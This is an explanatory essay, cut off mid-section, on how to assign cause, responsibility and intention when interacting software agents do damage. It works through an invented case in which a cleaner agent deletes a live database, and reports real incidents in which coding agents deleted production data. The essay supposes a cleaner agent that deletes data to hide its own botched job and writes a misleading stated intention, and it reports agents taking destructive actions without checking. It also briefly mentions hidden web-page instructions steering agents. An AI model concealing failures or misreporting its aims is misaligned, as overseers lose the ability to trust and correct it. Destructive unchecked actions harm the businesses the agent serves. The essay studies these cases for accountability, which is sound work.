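# Responsibility for outcomes in systems of interacting software agents: event records and recorded intentions

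## What happened, who caused it and who meant it

Software agents are programs that choose their own actions to carry out a task. Companies now run several of them side by side, and the agents pass work to one another with little human supervision. When such a group does damage, somebody has to establish what happened, which agents caused it, and whether any of them meant it. Computer scientists were working on these questions well before today's language models, drawing on philosophy and law. The main evidence is the event log, a time-ordered record of what the agents did, including their messages, tool calls and file changes, and the results of each. Some argue that even a complete event log cannot show who meant an outcome unless the agents also recorded their intentions. Others reply that the log is enough, that investigators can work out the intentions, or that intentions matter less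 than people suppose.

### The lost database

An invented case makes the dispute concrete. A company runs three agents on its servers. A planner agent hands out work, a cleaner agent keeps the disks from filling up, and a backup agent copies the customer database and removes old copies. One evening the planner asks the cleaner to free disk space. The cleaner deletes a folder that holds the live customer database. The same night the backup agent, following its retention rule, deletes every copy older than thirty days, and with them the only good backup. (The newer copies are corrupt, and nobody has noticed.) The event log of the night has four lines:

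```
22:04  planner  sends cleaner the request "free 200 GB on disk 2"   delivered
22:07  cleaner  deletes folder /disk2/shop_tmp                      done, 214 GB freed
02:00  backup   deletes copies older than 30 days                   done, 1 copy removed
06:31  planner  tries to restore the customer database              failed, no usable copy
```

The company would still have its data if the cleaner had left the live database's folder alone, or if the backup agent had not deleted the old copy, which the planner could have restored.

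Even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, its four lines would be the same under at least three explanations of why the cleaner deleted the folder. The cleaner may have mistaken the folder for a cache, a store of temporary files that the system can rebuild. It may have known that this would delete the customer data, and accepted the loss to free the space. Or it may have been hiding a compression run that it had botched two days before, whose half-written output was in the same folder.

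A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, adds that a single call to the cloud provider deleted both because the backups were stored on the same volume as the live data. One three-month-old copy survived. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not checked. This resembles the innocent account of the cleaner, except that the agent gave it afterwards, when asked. Crane put more weight on the circumstances,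 above all on a provider whose interface let one call destroy a volume and its backups without confirmation.

In other cases the parties disagree even about the cause. An Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025 lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that company insiders told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechTarget, Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and was due to "user error". Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before a meeting on the subject. The parties disagree about whether to call the cause the engineers who let the agent make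 changes or the agent that made them.

### Three questions

An event record can show what happened, though it may contain less information than it seems to. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase, which is found broken an hour later. The robot's log records bumper contacts, but contact with a wall looks the same as contact with the vase. An expert might notice that wall contacts come about 30 seconds apart, or 5 seconds apart during a turn, and that one contact came after 15 seconds. The expert could conclude that the robot hit something unexpected, but it may have been the vase or a cat that then jumped into the vase. In the log of the lost database, by contrast, anyone can see which agent deleted what, and when.

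To find who caused an outcome, we look for its actual causes, which are the events that made a difference to that particular outcome. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, contrast actual causes with general statements such as "smoking causes cancer". Even if cleaning agents tend to delete too much, this cleaner may not have destroyed this database. The usual test is that an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Both deletions pass this test, and the planner's request does too if the cleaner would otherwise have left the disk alone that night. The test fails in some well-known cases, such as when either of two events would have been enough on its own, and formal definitions of cause try to fix this.

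An agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about. A foreseen side effect is an outcome the agent expected but did not act to bring about. If the cleaner mistook the folder for a cache, it intended to free space and did not foresee the loss. If it knew the data would be lost and accepted that, the loss was a foreseen side effect. If it was hiding a failed job, it intended to make the botched output disappear, which is a worse aim than freeing space, but the loss of the customer data may still have been incidental. In none of these accounts did the cleaner set out to destroy the database. An investigator who asks whether the cleaner "meant it" therefore has to specify which outcome the question is about.

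*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) defines an intention as a directed notion about a possible outcome. It adds that an intention requires neither intelligent thought nor free will, so speaking of a program's intention need not imply that the program has a mind. The paper belongs to Promise Theory, Burgess's account of cooperation between independent agents, in which no agent can see inside another. Agents therefore have to rely on each other's promises. A promise is an agent's announced intention about its own behaviour.

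People who build audit tools for agents mostly leave out the question of intention. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor must be able to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for one agent calling another, has twelve fields, including both agents' identities, the permissions and the outcome, but none for purpose. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes logging that makes delegated actions auditable "without intent inference".

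### Responsibility, duty and accountability

Responsibility relates an agent to an outcome that others can attribute to it. Causal, moral and legal responsibility for the same outcome can fall on different parties. An agent is causally responsible for whatever its actions caused. For moral responsibility, Dastani and Yazdanpanah adopt three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees: the agent is autonomous, acts intentionally and can tell right from wrong; its action caused the outcome; and it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The last condition depends partly on what the agent knew. In Dastani and Yazdanpanah's example, a self-driving car turns a corner and hits a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from it. The car caused the accident, but its ignorance may excuse it unless it could have learned of the pedestrian by asking another car with a clear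 view. Similarly, whether ignorance excuses a cleaner that mistook a database for a cache may depend on whether it could have looked inside the folder.

Courts assign legal responsibility, or liability, and not necessarily to the machine. Kacianka and colleagues note that if an attacker had hijacked the robot in the vase example, the owner might be blamed for failing to install a security update, or the manufacturer for poor protection.

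A duty is a stated requirement on an agent's conduct, so others can check whether the agent has breached it. If the company had told the cleaner to ask a person before deleting any folder larger than 100 GB, anyone could find the breach from the log alone, which records a deletion of 214 GB and no question to anyone. An agent's principal is the person, organisation or other agent it acts for. The planner is the cleaner's principal, and the company is the planner's.

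Accountability means being answerable to someone for an outcome, with a duty to explain and possible consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term. Cranefield and Oren find a common core in which one party gives an account to another that is entitled to demand it. The account is followed by a debate about it and a judgment. Someone can be causally responsible for an outcome without being accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow the example of a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty. The strangers start talking and later marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody will call the passenger to account for it.

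### Why people ask

People assign responsibility so that they can repair failures, compensate those harmed, punish those responsible and decide whom to trust. Cranefield and Oren draw a similar list from work on public services, with a guarantee that the failure will not happen again in place of the decision about trust.

These purposes do not all require the same facts. To rebuild the database, the company needs to know what was in it and what survives elsewhere; PocketOS pieced bookings together from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. To prevent a repeat, its engineers need to know the causes. They may need to know more than that, because clearer folder names would help a cleaner that makes mistakes but not one that hides its failures. Customers who want compensation will look for a person or firm that can pay. Punishment is the purpose people most readily connect with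 intention, though it is far from clear what punishing a program would involve beyond switching it off or removing its permissions. Cranefield and Oren do expect some deterrent effect, reasoning that a rational agent will give priority to goals for which it may have to answer.

The company must decide whether to trust the cleaner to run again the next evening. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) treats trustworthiness as an agent's record of keeping a particular promise, as judged by whoever relies on it. After a breach, the relying party can watch the agent more closely or use a different one. But after a single breach, an agent that guessed wrongly has the same record as one that concealed what it did, though few operators would want to treat the two alike.

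### Language-model agents and delegation

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program that can act. In Burgess's description, the program sends the model the task, the current state and a list of available tools. The model, which keeps no memory of earlier exchanges, returns text and instructions for using the tools. The program decides whether to carry out the instructions, runs the tools and sends the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Different firms may have written the program, the model and the tools, so "the cleaner decided" is shorthand for a process involving all three. Burgess places responsibility for acting on the model's reply with the surrounding program, because it can reject it, and ultimate responsibility with the agent's owner.

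An older design, the BDI agent, uses explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions to choose its actions. An inspector can in principle look up the agent's intention if someone has kept a record of it. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos therefore require an accountable agent to keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer questions later. A language-model agent has no comparable store unless its builders add one.

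Agents delegate much as people do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. An orchestrator, such as the planner, may direct sub-agents, or agents of equal standing may hand tasks to each other. As the chains lengthen, an agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, without checking whether it makes sense in context, and a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through many agents. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

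Long chains also leave gaps in the evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had set the task, so an investigator can see which agent acted but cannot trace the action back to the agent that requested it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends logging every handover, with the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. In the case of the lost database, the log has all of these for the planner's request except the authorisation, and adding it would not show which of the three accounts of the cleaner is correct.

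### Four views

Four views compete on what an investigator needs beyond that point.

- A good causal record is enough, because responsibility follows from which events made the difference and which agents were behind them.
- Agents must record what they intend, by storing a statement of goal, plan or expected effect before or during the action, because the events alone do not reveal it.
- Investigators can work intentions out from a model of the agent, as *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes to do by comparing the agent with the best and worst possible ones for reaching the event.
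- Duties settle responsibility, so that the thing to establish is whether an agent breached a stated requirement, whatever it was aiming at.

The views differ on the factual question of whether the same events can fit different intentions, or whether a fuller log would always be enough to distinguish a mistaken cleaner from a deceitful one. They also differ on whether anyone should believe an agent's stated reasons, since a cleaner trying to hide a failed job could write "removing cache" in its record beforehand. Inferring the intention avoids relying on the agent's word but requires an accurate model of the agent, which an investigator may not have. Another disagreement concerns losses that no single agent intended, where an investigator may find no guilty purpose although the harm is real. The views also differ on whether law and ordinary moral judgement need intention at all, or need it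 only for some of the purposes for which people assign responsibility.

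## The view that a good causal record is enough

Defenders of the causal view start from a premise that is hard to dispute, that an agent cannot be responsible for an outcome it played no part in causing. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares definitions of accountability from political science, psychology, management and computer science, and finds causation at the core of them all. The definitions differ in many other ways, such as whether a principal may punish an agent for what it did or only for refusing to explain it. Causation also has an exact definition. An investigator who has a complete log and a model of how the parts of the system depend on one another can calculate which events made a difference to the outcome. A second investigator with the same log and model will get the same answer, and neither has to rely on an agent's own account.

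Few writers claim that a good causal record is enough by itself. Kacianka and Pretschner write that causation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. They also require a person or company that can answer for the outcome, someone with the right to ask for that answer, and a standard of normal conduct. They do not require intention, and they describe causes as "purely technical, without any notion of intent".

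### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations for how some depend on others. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, which does not explain them. Each endogenous variable has a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables, so anyone who knows the exogenous values can work out all the rest. A drawing of the model has a dot for each variable and an arrow from one to another if the second variable's function uses the first.

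A model of the lost database needs four endogenous variables, each of which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

```
R   the planner sends its request             R = u1
C   the cleaner deletes the live database     C = R
B   the backup agent deletes the old copy     B = u2
L   the company loses its customer data       L = C and B
```

The exogenous variables u1 and u2 stand for the full disk that prompted the planner and the retention rule that the backup agent follows, respectively. The second equation holds only if the cleaner would have left the disk alone that night without a request. According to the log, R, C, B and L were all 1.

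Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, apply such a model to a story from the Roman historian Livy. The commander Titus Manlius ordered his troops not to leave their posts. His son, out on patrol, met an enemy commander who insulted him. He fought the man, won, and rode back to tell his father, who had him executed for breaking discipline. In the model, the insults lead to the son's reaction, the reaction to the duel, and the duel to the breach. To find out whether a duel would have broken discipline even without provocation, we cut the arrow that leads into the duel, set the duel to "true", and recompute what follows. To find out whether discipline would have survived if the son had ignored the insults, which is a counterfactual question, we keep the insults as they were, cut the arrow from the insults to the reaction,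 set the reaction to "false", and recompute. Discipline survives, and although the model contains nothing about why the son fought, Kacianka and colleagues conclude that the father was right to hold him to account.

The same procedure works on the database. If we keep u1 and u2, cut the arrow from R to C, and set C to 0, then L becomes 0.

In their earlier work on the cleaning robot and the vase, Kacianka and colleagues have an investigator build the model by combining the log with a system model (facts such as the robot's top speed) and a world model (laws such as gravity). The investigator draws a dot for every fact in the log. Solid arrows join facts whose causal link somebody observed, and dashed arrows join facts that must be linked if the laws in the two models hold. Anything unknown or overlooked goes into a "background" that may distort the result. The log must be sound (everything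 it records happened), complete (it contains everything it should) and tamper-proof. Kacianka and colleagues expect this method to produce a list of possible causes and suspects for a judge or a developer to consider, and they accept that "We do not know" will sometimes be the best available answer.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition of cause

The usual test of cause, the but-for test, is good enough for the lost database, but it fails in an example from Judea Pearl that Kacianka and colleagues retell. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. If one rifleman had not fired, the other would still have killed the prisoner, so by the but-for test neither rifleman caused the death. Kacianka and Pretschner give a version with cars, in which Alice is texting at the wheel and Bob runs a red light. Bob would still have caused the crash if Alice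 had been watching the road, so by the same test her texting was not a cause, though most people would count it as one.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl devised a definition to handle such cases, and Halpern published a modified version in 2015. In that version, an event X, or a set of events X, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X happened, and so did the outcome.
- There is some set of other variables W, which may be empty, such that the outcome disappears if we change X while holding W at the values it had in reality.
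- X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of X meets both of the other conditions.

The requirement that X happened excludes agents that only planned or considered an act. If W is empty, the condition about W is the but-for test. Otherwise, we can hold fixed a fact about what really happened, which stops a substitute cause from producing the outcome in the imagined case. Earlier versions of the definition let the investigator give W values it never had, subject to further restrictions, but the 2015 version allows only the real ones. Without the ban on superfluous parts, "the cleaner deleted the folder and the planner tried a restore at 06:31" would count as a cause of the loss, because removing both events removes the loss.

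In the lost database, both deletions and the planner's request meet all three conditions with W empty.

### Degree of responsibility

A definition that only sorts events into causes and non-causes treats a voter in a landslide like the voter who broke a tie. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a finer measure in 2004. The degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome is 0 if the event is not a cause, and otherwise

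```
1 / (k + 1)
```

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we would have to change, from the values they really had, before the event became decisive. An event is decisive if changing it alone would change the outcome. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before the result, now 6 to 5, depended on any one of the remaining six. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5 to begin with, each voter in the majority would score 1.

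In the lost database case, nothing else has to change before the cleaner's deletion becomes decisive, so k is 0 and the cleaner scores 1. The backup agent also scores 1. The two scores add up to more than 1 because they measure how close each event came to being decisive, not each agent's share of the blame. A court therefore could not use them to divide the damages.

In a variant of this case, the company keeps no backups and has a fourth agent, an archiver. One evening the cleaner and the archiver each ask the storage service to delete the live database. The service carries out all such requests together at midnight, and either one would have been enough. If A stands for the archiver's request, the equation for the loss becomes L = C or A. Removing one request leaves the other, so neither passes the but-for test. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the pair of requests, because the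 data survive only if we remove both, and each request is part of that cause. Chockler and Halpern used an earlier version of the definition, which counts each request as a cause by itself. The cleaner's request becomes decisive only if we cancel one other event, the archiver's request, so k is 1 and the two agents each score 1/2.

If ten agents sent the same request, each would score 1/10. This score reasonably measures how little depended on any one agent, but it is a poor guide to how much needs fixing, because the company would have to stop all ten.

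### Preemption and omission

Suppose the storage service carries out each request at once instead of waiting until midnight. The cleaner's deletion goes through at 22:07. The archiver's request for the same folder arrives at 22:09 and fails because the folder no longer exists. Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Under the but-for test, the cleaner did not cause the loss, since the archiver would have destroyed the data two minutes later.

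The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the answer most people would give, provided that the model separates sending a request from removing the folder. Let S be 1 if the archiver's request actually removes the folder. Then

```
S = A and not C
L = C or S
```

The actual value of S was 0. If we hold S at 0 and change C to 0, the company keeps its data, so the cleaner's deletion is a cause. The archiver's action is not a cause, because as long as the cleaner's deletion stands, the data are gone whatever the archiver does. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore gives the archiver a score of 0. It gives the cleaner a score of 1, because holding S at its actual value does not count as a change.

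This result depends on the log entry showing that the archiver's request failed. If the log recorded requests but not their results, it would look the same in this case and in the one where the service acts at midnight, even though the scores differ. The result also depends on the modeler, who could have written L = C or A and given each agent 1/2. The archiver's score of 0 is right as a measure of what the archiver caused. But few people would use that score to decide how far to trust the archiver, since it sent the same request as the cleaner and failed only because it was late.

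A failure to act can be a cause, because a variable that stays "false" can make as much difference as one that becomes "true". Kacianka and Pretschner work through the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road. The car's software repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted. In the model, the car swerves or brakes if the software, the emergency brake or the driver acts, but none of them did, so the car hit her. Setting the driver's variable to "true" prevents the collision, so the driver's failure to act was a cause, and by the same test so was Uber's failure. The paper then considers a car designed so that the driver cannot influence it. In that case, setting the driver's variable to "true" changes nothing, so the driver is not a cause and nobody can hold the driver accountable.

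The example also shows how much a verdict can depend on the modeller's choices. Volvo, which built the chassis, said that its collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash but that Uber had turned it off. Kacianka and Pretschner's model has a single variable for Uber, which covers both what the software did and whether Uber disabled the brake. In the worked case that variable is "false", so whether the brake works depends on Volvo alone, and Volvo's inaction is therefore a cause of the death. A model with a separate variable for Uber's switching off the brake would clear Volvo. Kacianka and Pretschner concede that causes are always relative to a model, and that a biased model can introduce social judgements into the result.

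Omissions raise a further problem, as the lost database shows. If somebody had tested the newer backup copies and replaced the corrupt ones, the data would have survived, so the missing test is a cause with a score of 1. But the log has no line for it, and the definition does not show whose omission it was. The data would also have survived if the company had rented a second storage account, or if an engineer had happened to copy the database to a laptop that afternoon. To avoid counting these as causes too, a modeller has to include only the omissions of those who could be expected to act. Kacianka and Pretschner build this expectation into their definition, under which an entity is responsible for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had the entity acted normally. What counts as normal depends on standards of conduct, which no causal calculation can supply. For omissions, the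 causal view therefore depends partly on the view that duties settle responsibility.

### Deciding what to log

Causal models can also help decide what to log before anything goes wrong. If there is no causal path from an agent's action to an outcome, the agent cannot be accountable for that outcome, and the system does not need to log the action for that purpose. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of the Uber car's colour, which presumably made no difference to the crash. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that this also helps with privacy, because a company that can show that religion or skin colour has no causal influence in its system can justify not storing them.

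The main worked example in the 2020 paper concerns a drone that crashes in bad weather. The weather influences the pilot's decision to fly. The weather and the type of permission the pilot holds together determine the legal visibility limit, and the permission also influences whether the drone takes off. An investigator who wants to isolate the pilot's effect on the crash must account for back-door paths, indirect connections that could make the pilot look more or less influential than he was. The only one here runs from the pilot back to the weather, through the visibility limit to the permission, and on to take-off. The weather and the permission both affect the visibility limit, and a variable affected from both sides of a path blocks that path unless the analysis holds the variable fixed. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that the system has to log only the pilot's action, the take-off,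 the flight and the crash.

This is a correct way to isolate the pilot's effect. But the question in the example was who is accountable when a drone crashes in weather the pilot had no permission to fly in, and a log that omits the weather or the permission could not show that the pilot had broken a rule. What a system must log depends on what people will later need to find out, and causal contribution is only one possibility.

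The answer changes if an attacker may have influenced both the pilot and the drone. The log then has to contain a proxy for the attacker, such as intrusion detection records, to separate the pilot's effect from the attacker's. Alternatively, the designers can make sure that the attacker cannot reach the remote control and that the pilot has no other way to steer. They can then estimate the pilot's effect on the remote control and the remote control's effect on the drone, and combine the two. In a group of software agents, the equivalent of the attacker would be a hidden instruction on a web page that both the planner and the cleaner had read.

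Kacianka and colleagues also collect "accountability patterns", which are arrangements of arrows that a designer can look for in a system. In one, from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, an agent acts on some intermediate thing that produces the effect, and a principal outside the chain may demand an explanation. Another, from the management method RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), adds a single party that instructs the agent and answers for the result. The choice of pattern affects who is accountable for the Uber crash. Lindberg's pattern gives no clear answer, because one path to the accident starts from the driver and another from the developers who disabled the emergency brake. Under RACI, Uber is accountable because it stands above both.

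The same is true of the lost database. Lindberg's pattern fits the cleaner and the backup agent equally well, while RACI picks out the company, and would do so no matter which agent had deleted which file. The two papers also differ on whether the cleaner could be the accountable party. In the 2020 paper, a machine can be the agent that gives an account, as long as its principal is a person or a company. In the 2021 paper, only people and companies can be accountable, so the cleaner is a component and there is little reason to ask what it intended.

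All this requires a model. According to the 2020 paper, building one still takes human work, the functions are often hard to specify, and software at that time could compute actual causes automatically only in models whose variables each have two values.

### Finding the faulty step

People rarely write down equations for a team of language-model agents. Researchers have instead tried to identify, directly from the log of a failed run, the agent and the step that made it fail. This task is known as failure attribution. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test, with the added rule that if there are several decisive errors, the earliest is the root cause.

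*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the field's first benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs on tasks that call for web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents in 126 of them, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, in several rounds, until they agreed. The best early methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found about as many steps. When Wang and colleagues repeated one of the original methods, in which a language model reads the whole log at once, it found 13.5% of the steps in the algorithm-built set, compared with 19.1% for a random choice.

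Wang and colleagues' own method, CHIEF, did much better by giving the log a causal structure. A language model divides the run into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps wherever one used the output of another. It also describes what success would have looked like for each subtask. The method then works backwards from the failure, discards subtasks that met their description, and checks whether each remaining error began where it appeared or came from an earlier step. It ignores errors that the agents later corrected. The resulting graph alone does not explain the improvement. On the hand-designed set, adding the graph without the later stages raised the share of steps found from 5% to 19% but lowered the share of agents found from 50% to 38%.

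On that set, an older method, FAMAS by Yu Ge and colleagues, still found more of the steps than CHIEF (41% versus 29%). FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical differences, and it used about eight times as much text as CHIEF.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report step accuracy 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two halves of Who&When. Their method traces how an error spreads from step to step, looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and shortlists at most four candidates. The gain is small in absolute terms, since 3.45 points on 58 logs is two logs. The method also uses a language model to judge whether repairing each candidate would have saved the run, without rerunning it to test the counterfactual that the definition requires.

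Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that the logs record too little. Who&When records each agent's output but not the input it was given, and they judge that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably find the fault. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with every prompt, message, tool result and setting, and software for rerunning each case. Given only the agents' outputs, the same method found the faulty step in 17% of cases. The full record raised this to 30%, and replay from a suspect step raised it to 33%. These results support the causal view's case for better logs, but even with the full record and replay, the method picked the wrong step in about two thirds of cases.

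The highest figures come from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). *ASCon* represents each run as a graph of steps and a graph of agents, and trains a network to predict which steps and agents people or programs have marked as faulty, without working out any counterfactuals. On a set of logs called TracerTraj, the network found 81% of the agents and 63% of the steps marked as faulty, compared with 54% and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model.

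| Source | Logs | Agents found | Steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-built | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

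The sets of logs differ in difficulty, so a method with a higher figure on one set is not necessarily better than a method tested on another. Both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also gave their methods the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. Without that answer, CHIEF's step accuracy on the algorithm-built set fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

Specialists with a complete record can still disagree about which step was to blame. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled cases independently, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

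Some of this disagreement may arise because the benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, so if one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the checker. In the case of the lost database, the decisive step under the first definition is the cleaner's deletion at 22:07. Under the second, it is the backup agent's removal of the last good copy at 02:00, because until then someone could still have restored the data. Both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1. The log and the causal model are the same under both definitions, so singling out one agent depends on a convention about which step counts as decisive.

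A failure that builds up from many small deviations may have no decisive step under either definition, and Wang and colleagues say they have not tested their method on such failures.

### The same score for three different cleaners

Suppose that all these difficulties are solved, and an investigator with a complete log, an agreed model and a perfect method establishes that the cleaner's deletion was an actual cause of the loss, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The cleaner may have mistaken the folder for a cache, known that the data would go and accepted this, or been hiding a botched compression run. In all three cases, C was 1 and k was 0. The measure ranks the contributions of different events. It does not cover what the cleaner believed or intended, which is all that differs between the three cases.

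A causal model can include a variable for whether the cleaner believed the folder was a cache. If the cleaner did believe this, and would otherwise have left the folder alone, the false belief would itself be a cause of the loss. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have also used such models to define blameworthiness and intention. But the four-line log doesn't record what the cleaner believed, so the investigator would have to find that out from another source.

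Kacianka and Pretschner have themselves changed their position on whether responsibility requires intention. Their 2020 paper holds that it "requires some intention on part of the causing agent", so a driver who loses consciousness and crashes causes the accident but is not responsible for it. In their 2021 paper, responsibility depends instead on commitment, ability to affect the outcome, and departure from normal conduct. This later definition is much easier to apply to a machine, but unlike the earlier one, it does not separately consider whether a departure from normal conduct was deliberate.

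Defenders of the causal view can reply that repairing a system does not require the distinction. Chen and colleagues say that the purpose of failure attribution is to repair and improve systems. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), likewise treats diagnosis as a guide to improvement. The company could make the storage service refuse to delete any folder that holds a live database. It could also forbid the backup agent to remove an old copy until it has successfully restored a newer one. Either measure would have saved the data whether the cleaner was mistaken, indifferent or covering its tracks, because the deletion led to the loss through the same events in all three cases, and either measure would have interrupted them.

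The reply is right about how to prevent this particular loss, and an engineer with only one afternoon should probably use it to put those two measures in place. The reply is weaker as an account of repair in general, because both measures leave the cleaner unchanged. If the cleaner deleted the folder to hide a failed job, it may have hidden other failed jobs, and an engineer who knows only that the cleaner scored 1 has no reason to look for them.

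## The view that agents must record what they intend

To judge whether the cleaner is likely to have hidden other failed jobs, the company has to know why it deleted the folder. The argument for recording intentions starts from needs like this one and has three premises:

1. Some judgements of responsibility depend on whether the outcome matched what the agent was aiming at.
2. The aim is a fact about the agent, not about the sequence of events.
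3. The best time to capture the aim is when the agent forms it.

The conclusion is that agents must store a statement of what they intend, before they act or while they do so.

The first premise is modest because it covers only some judgements, such as whether to let the cleaner run again. It also covers moral blame, if we accept Braham and van Hees's condition that an agent must act intentionally to be morally responsible.

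The second premise is less secure, because aims can leave traces in events. If the cleaner had also erased the error messages from its botched compression run, the log would be evidence of concealment. Writing a goal into a program's own memory is also an event, and a log that covered it would contain the aim. A defender of the causal view could therefore accept recorded intentions as one more kind of log entry. The premise is safest if it claims only that outward actions, such as messages, tool calls and file changes, may not be enough to determine the aim.

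One argument for the third premise is that an agent that explains itself afterwards may no longer have the information about what it intended. A language model keeps no memory between exchanges, so when the founder of PocketOS asked the coding agent for its reasons, the model had to compose an answer from whatever text the surrounding program sent it. An entry made at the time avoids this problem, but the agent may change its plan after making the entry, or may write what it expects its readers to approve of.

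Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that recording intentions is the best way to learn an agent's aim, not that agents must do it. If investigators could work out the aim from a good model of the agent, a record would only save them work.

### Intention as commitment

The design of BDI agents comes from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want to spend the evening at a concert and also want to spend it at home, but cannot sensibly intend both. An intention commits a person to a course of action. People who intend something work out how to achieve it, rule out conflicting plans, and keep at it unless they have a reason to reconsider.

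Bratman used these signs to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. A terror bomber plans to break the enemy's morale by killing children. A strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and expects the blast to kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but only the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, and only he would reject a troop movement because it would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Similarly, a cleaner that wanted its botched output to disappear would have a reason to look for other copies of it, while a cleaner that merely foresaw the loss of the customer data would have no reason to look for other copies of the data.

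Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this account into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In outline, their definitions are:

```
PGOAL(p)   =  BEL(not p)  and  GOAL(later p),
              and the agent keeps this goal until BEL(p) or BEL(never p)
INTEND(a)  =  PGOAL(the agent has done a, having believed
              just beforehand that it was about to do a)
```

BEL stands for what the agent believes. PGOAL is a persistent goal, which the agent gives up only when it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Requiring the belief beforehand excludes accidental actions. Cohen and Levesque also discuss a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. If the patient learns that it will not hurt, they still have the goal of getting the filling but are not committed to feeling pain, so the pain was never part of the intention.

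Under these definitions, the goal of freeing 200 GB ends once the space is free, and the goal of hiding the botched output ends once the output is gone. The deletion at 22:07 achieved both at once, so the logged time at which the cleaner stopped does not reveal which goal it had.

### The cleaner as a BDI agent

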